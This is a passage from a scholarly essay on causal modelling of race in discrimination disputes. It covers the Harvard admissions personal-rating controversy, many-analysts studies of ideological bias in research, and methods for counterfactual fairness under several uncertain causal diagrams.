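Hu could answer that the comparison with murder works because "killing" describes the cause neutrally. A researcher running an audit study can also describe the cause neutrally, by listing what was printed on the résumés. But a researcher who says that race affects health across a whole country has no such list to put in place of the word "race". General causes are also more informative than particular ones. For example, it is more useful to know that a bird pecks at anything red than that it once pecked at something crimson. If names, accents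 and postcodes had nothing in common except their place in an unjust social order, nobody could state what they cause together without using a moral concept.

However, they may also have a stereotype in common. Employers might associate all of them with it and therefore respond to them in the same way, and a psychologist could describe the stereotype without condemning it. Hu still has to explain what injustice itself contributes beyond the beliefs, laws and institutions that an unjust society contains. If those alone account for every difference in callbacks, moral facts seem to have no further causal role.

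If values only select the question, the critics must also explain what "What is the effect of race?" means, because researchers publish answers to it. They can replace it with narrower questions about names and parents' jobs, but then they must explain why an experiment on names is evidence about race. Weinberger's account of names as signals explains this for résumés, but it doesn't settle whether an employer's further assumptions about class are part of race or only associated with it.

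McDonald's relativism raises the related question of whether any modal profile is better than another. If none is, the Queen's failure to water the flowers is as much a cause of their death as the gardener's, relative to a profile in which she might have watered them. A philosopher can accept that, but a court deciding whether an applicant was denied a job because of her race needs a reason to choose one profile over another. If that reason is moral, the relativist will say that it only guides the court's choice among causal facts, while Hu can ask why the other causal facts should count as facts about race.

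## Telling a factual disagreement from a moral one

A tribunal with two rival diagrams in front of it does not have to decide whether Hu is right about causal facts. It needs to know how much of the disagreement evidence could resolve. The two sides can find out by working through five steps, preferably before anyone calculates a result:

1. Each side writes down its target quantity.
2. Each side lists the variables it varies, holds fixed or leaves out, with a reason for each choice.
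3. Each side names an observation that would change its mind.
4. Both sides agree, at least for the sake of argument, on what the analysis is for, and see whether they still disagree.
5. Both sides imagine that the groups had changed places, and check whether they would make the same choices.

Writing down what each side is trying to measure is sometimes enough to show that their figures don't conflict. In the hiring dispute, the applicants' 19 points and the company's 10 measure different things, so neither side has to show that the other made a mistake.

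Each side takes a definite position when it lists its variables. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) point out that two very different theories of counterfactuals both begin by determining which facts to keep fixed. The reasons for the list matter as much as the list. "Applicants have their referrals before the interview" is a factual claim that the company's records can confirm. "An employer may trust a colleague's word" is a moral judgement. "We have no data on trade certificates" is neither, and it means the answer could change.

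The two sides should describe observations in words that both accept. People who disagree about what race is can still agree on how changing the names on résumés affected callbacks.

If one side can't name any observation that would change its mind, the disagreement may be moral, but it may also be about a fact that nobody can observe. For example, no record shows whether a particular woman from group B would have had a referral as a member of group A, yet two statisticians could disagree about that without disagreeing about right and wrong. To tell these cases apart, both sides can suppose that they learned the answer. If they would then agree, the dispute was factual, even though no study could have settled it.

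Agreeing on a purpose often narrows a dispute. If the hiring company wants to know whether to retrain its managers, both sides can accept the 10-point figure, because retraining would not change who has referrals. If the purpose is to compensate rejected applicants, the two sides will still disagree about whether the company owes anything for the other 9 points.

Swapping the groups is meant to catch people who choose their method to suit the group they favour. But *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticises methods that treat groups as interchangeable, because this obscures the particular oppression each group has faced. An applicant might defend referrals among people whom employers have long shut out, while objecting to referrals among people who have always had jobs. She has not necessarily cheated, but she has to include that history in her list of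 reasons so that others can check it.

### Harvard's personal rating, step by step

The economists Peter Arcidiacono and David Card disagreed over whether to control for the personal rating that Harvard's staff gave applicants. Since both were testifying about whether Harvard penalised Asian Americans, they could probably have agreed to estimate how much Harvard's own staff lowered an applicant's chances because he was Asian American instead of white.

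They would have disagreed about whether to include the rating in their lists of variables, because one side would have claimed that it contains bias and the other that it contains information missing from the rest of the data.

An experiment could test them by having new readers rate a sample of the files with names and other signs of ethnicity removed. If the gap in ratings disappeared, Card would have a strong reason to stop controlling for the original rating. If all of it remained, Arcidiacono would have a strong reason to control for it. But the experiment would be hard to do well. An essay about interpreting for a grandmother at the hospital may be the best evidence of an applicant's kindness, and nobody could hide the family's background without spoiling the essay.

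If the experiment worked and the purpose was to decide whether Harvard's staff discriminated, the result would settle most of the dispute. To decide whether Asian American applicants lost places because of their race, researchers would also have to look for bias in the letters from teachers and counsellors.

One test for Harvard's defenders is whether they would still have trusted the letters to explain the gap if the staff had given white applicants the lower personal ratings. Its critics have to explain why they treated Asian American applicants' lower personal ratings as a sign of bias but accepted their higher academic ratings. They can fairly answer that alumni interviewers saw much less difference in personal qualities than the staff did. The same kind of evidence would have counted if the groups had been reversed.

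The Harvard dispute is mostly about a question of fact, what Harvard's staff did, which the economists' data could not fully answer. It also raises the moral and legal question of whether Harvard is responsible for other people's letters. Most disputes about discrimination will probably mix factual and moral questions in a similar way. *Bostock* is unusual in involving almost no factual disagreement, since both sides agreed about which employees the employer would fire.

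### Whether analysts' choices follow their politics

A tribunal would have less need for these steps if experts chose their controls in much the same way whatever their views. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much such choices vary by giving 29 teams (61 analysts) the same records and asking whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The records covered 2,053 male players in the top leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and their encounters with 3,147 referees. Two people had rated the players' skin colour from photographs, where available.

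The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the darkest-skinned players had 31% higher odds of a red card than the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found none. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

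Between them, the teams used 21 different sets of control variables, perhaps partly because the question did not specify which quantity to estimate. One team could compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned ones, while another compared only players in the same position. If defenders receive more red cards and dark-skinned players more often play in defence, the two teams will get different numbers and both can be right.

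Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about the answer readily explained the differences. But those beliefs, about whether referees are biased, were factual, and the study did not test whether analysts with different moral or political views choose different controls.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for that connection in a similar experiment. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same surveys to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before analysing any data, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then estimated 1,253 statistical models.

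The averages differed little, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that immigration increases support. After adjusting for team size and the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a larger difference of 0.085, enough to move an estimate from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted results. They attribute 68% of this difference to five choices, such as whether a team measured immigration by the foreign-born share of the population or by annual net migration.

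The 68% may be too high. Borjas and Breznau scored each of the 58 combinations of choices by the average result of the models that used it, so where only a few teams used a combination, its score largely repeats those teams' own results.

In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Breznau and other colleagues held the teams' choices of model fixed and concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau object that researchers' politics affects the results through those choices, so holding them fixed hides its effect. The hiring company's expert would hide the interviewers' prejudice in the same way by controlling for the interviewers' rating of "fit".

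Their critics also focus on a control variable. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When a category contains only one team, adjusting for that category absorbs the team's whole result, so nothing is left to compare with the team's politics. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original.

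Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that nothing in the critique required them to correct their conclusions. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes them for marking results as significant at looser thresholds than usual, 0.10 in the original article and 0.20 in a table in the reply. That criticism does not affect the difference of 0.085, which had a p-value of 0.008, but the difference rests on only nine anti-immigration teams.

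These experiments are good evidence that competent people make different choices with the same data, but only weak evidence that their politics explains the differences. Neither tested people drawing diagrams of race or sex. A tribunal should therefore not infer an expert's motives from their result. Khalifa (2026) observes in the abstract of a talk, *Causally Modeling the Value-Free Ideal*, that "influence" is itself a causal notion. Someone who says that values influenced an analysis is making a causal claim and should have to support it like any other.

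Many analysts give no reasons that a tribunal could examine. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) studied 60 papers that discussed race and fairness at a leading conference between 2018 and 2020. In a summary of the study, Abdu (2023) counted 14 ways of dividing people by race. The most common, used in 11 papers, had only two categories, Black and white or close equivalents. Some papers used more than one scheme.

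Only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their categories. Some reasons were technical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups, and others concerned the available data or the social setting. Different schemes can suit different problems, so the lack of stated reasons is more troubling than the variety. In *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) object that the usual categories come from the United States and fit badly in Europe, where race categories are uncommon.

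One person coded the papers for the review, and Abdu and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold beyond the sample. They also did not ask the papers' authors about their politics. Papers that described race as an abstract "sensitive attribute" often emphasised performance and seldom justice, but that could reflect the habits of computer science as easily as anyone's view of racial equality.

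### Reporting results under each diagram

Once the two sides have isolated a moral disagreement, an analyst can still show what follows from each position. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) do this for many diagrams at once. They resample the data repeatedly, search each sample for diagrams that fit it within limits set by the analyst, and test a program for counterfactual fairness under every diagram they find.

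In one test, they invented data on a group and two other variables. They measured how many people with an unfavourable prediction would have received a favourable one as members of the other group. For one type of program, the results were:

| What the analyst assumes | Predictions that would change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| Group comes before the other two variables | 58% | 50% to 67% |
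| Group does not directly affect the first variable | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

Ruling out a single arrow makes a program that looked very unfair look almost perfectly fair. The last interval is narrow because the analyst ruled out that arrow, so its narrowness is not evidence that the arrow is absent. A tribunal that saw only that row could not tell how much the result depended on the assumption.

The verdict can also stay much the same across different diagrams. Valério and colleagues trained three programs on the COMPAS records and assumed that race, age and sex come before a person's criminal record. Among white defendants predicted not to re-offend, changing the defendant's race to Black reversed between 27% and 42% of the predictions, depending on the program. For each program, the figure varied by less than five percentage points across the diagrams.

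All the diagrams assumed no hidden variables, and none could express the view that being heavily policed is part of what it means to be Black in America.

### Decisions that several diagrams support

People who disagree about a diagram may still agree about what to do. The hiring company and its rejected applicants both object to managers preferring group A among equally qualified people with the same referral status, so they could both support measures against that preference and leave the argument about referrals for later.

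Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, look for predictions that are fair under several diagrams at once. They allow for disagreement about which arrows exist, what the hidden variables are, and which paths should count. Requiring exact fairness under every plausible diagram can leave only one kind of program, which gives everybody the same prediction. They therefore allow a small difference ε between a person's prediction and the one she would have received as a member of another group:

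|prediction as she is − prediction with her group changed| ≤ ε

Where a diagram leaves that second prediction partly to chance, the condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The method searches for the most accurate program that meets these limits under every diagram on the list. Russell and colleagues tested it on the law school and COMPAS data, using two diagrams for each. The programs became less accurate as the limits became stricter, but on the COMPAS data they still did clearly better than giving everyone the same prediction.

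The hiring company shows what such a compromise involves. Suppose it treats groups A and B alike but gives applicants with a referral a better chance. If the path through referrals is fair, any advantage is acceptable. If the path is unfair, the advantage can be no larger than ε, because changing an applicant's group might change whether she has a referral. With ε at 5 points and δ at zero, the company could hire 26% of applicants without a referral and 31% of those with one:

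Group A: 0.60 × 31 + 0.40 × 26 = 29%

Group B: 0.30 × 31 + 0.70 × 26 = 27.5%

The gap falls from 19 points to 1.5. This rule satisfies both diagrams, but it gives the applicants nearly everything they wanted, since a referral used to be worth 30 points. When one side counts more paths as unfair than the other, satisfying both means satisfying the stricter side, apart from the allowance of ε.

The choice of δ can reverse that result. If the referral path is unfair, there is a 43% chance that an applicant from group B without a referral would have had one in group A, and a 50% chance that a referred applicant from group A would not have had one in group B. With δ at 0.5, one of the values Russell and colleagues tried, the condition only has to hold half the time. Neither chance exceeds 50%, so the condition is met however much a referral is worth, and the company could keep the full 30 points.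 Choosing ε and δ therefore decides most of the moral dispute, and a tribunal should not mistake them for technical settings.

Russell and colleagues reject giving each diagram a probability and averaging the results, because the averaged prediction could be seriously unfair to a particular person under one diagram, or even under all of them. They also mention that regulators may require a company to limit the worst case.

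A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, noted that the method still needs a list of candidate diagrams and asked where it would come from. If nobody proposes a diagram in which the referral path is unfair, the program will not protect anyone from unfairness along that path. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) also starts from models that other people have supplied and combines them to make fair predictions.

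Another approach is to base predictions only on information that a person's group could not have affected. Such predictions are always counterfactually fair, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) extends the idea to cases where analysts know only part of the diagram. Valério and colleagues describe the method as identifying variables that are safe to use even though some arrows remain uncertain. This approach can exclude a lot of useful information. In the hiring examples, group affects both referrals and trade certificates, so the company would have to ignore both.

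### Who should choose the diagram

When no decision satisfies everyone, somebody has to choose, and Greiner, who with Rubin proposed studying perceived race, holds that judges and laypeople can do so. This is plausible if experts put the choice in ordinary words. Most people could discuss whether a company may prefer an applicant because she has a friend on the staff, even if few could say whether R belongs in the adjustment set. They might also know more than a statistician about how people get such friends.

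Others worry that technical language keeps these people out. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, examines how programmers decide which variables stand in for race. A postcode or an arrest record may count as a proxy, but no formal property makes it one. The article argues that programmers have therefore taken on a role that once belonged to judges, although what counts as a proxy is a political question with no purely technical answer.

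Judges have also relied on intuitions about race without defending them, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* shows with the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military. In 1920 a district court in Oregon ruled that he could become a citizen under a law that admitted "free white persons". The Supreme Court later decided that he was not white, and treated the difference between Indians and white people as common knowledge. But courts publish their reasons, so people can still read and criticise them a century later, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that a programmer decided to keep her postcode.

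Documentation would reduce that difference. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) proposes a form called a CIRCSheet, on which developers record how they chose their racial categories and assigned people to them. Forms like this help outsiders object to these choices, but they don't give anyone the power to change them.

Russell and colleagues hope to take fairness "out of the hands of experts and make it available to everybody". Their software could make fair predictions easier to produce, but whoever supplies the causal diagrams and sets ε and δ still makes the important decisions.

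A sensible rule is that the choice belongs to whoever would have had to make it without a diagram. Legislatures and courts decided what employers may demand of applicants long before anyone calculated a path-specific effect, and drawing a diagram gives a company's analysts no new authority over that question. The analysts can tell a court how each option would change the figures, and they should also tell it when a choice that looks statistical is really about what the employer owes people.

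### Calling a dispute moral to avoid the facts

The procedure could be abused. A company losing an argument about evidence might claim that the disagreement is really about values, on which everyone is entitled to an opinion.

The panel's blind ratings showed that 5 points of the 10-point gap came from interviewers marking down group B's answers. Suppose the hiring company replies that "fit" is a matter of values. The company may be able to defend the other 5 points this way, since people can disagree about whether the interviewers asked fair questions. But it can't defend the 5 points that came from marking down, because the interviewers and the panel judged the same answers.

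Asking each side in advance what evidence would change its mind makes it harder for either to change its position unnoticed. If the company said beforehand that a blind panel's ratings would persuade it, everyone can see the change when it rejects those ratings. The same applies to applicants who say that referrals don't predict future performance. If the records show that referred employees stay longer, the applicants can still argue that referrals are unfair, but they should admit they were wrong about what referrals predict.

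People can evade a moral question by treating it as a factual one as easily as they can do the reverse. An employer that does not want to discuss whether its referral scheme is fair can commission study after study of how it works, and say each time that there is not yet enough evidence.

Either side can expose these evasions by asking the other what it would conclude if the disputed facts were true. An employer who thinks referrals are fair can easily answer that it may use them even if they account for 9 points of the gap. The company defending its interviewers would have to say that it treated group B applicants fairly even if the interviewers gave them lower marks for equally good answers. If it is unwilling to say that, its dispute with the applicants over those 5 points was about the facts.
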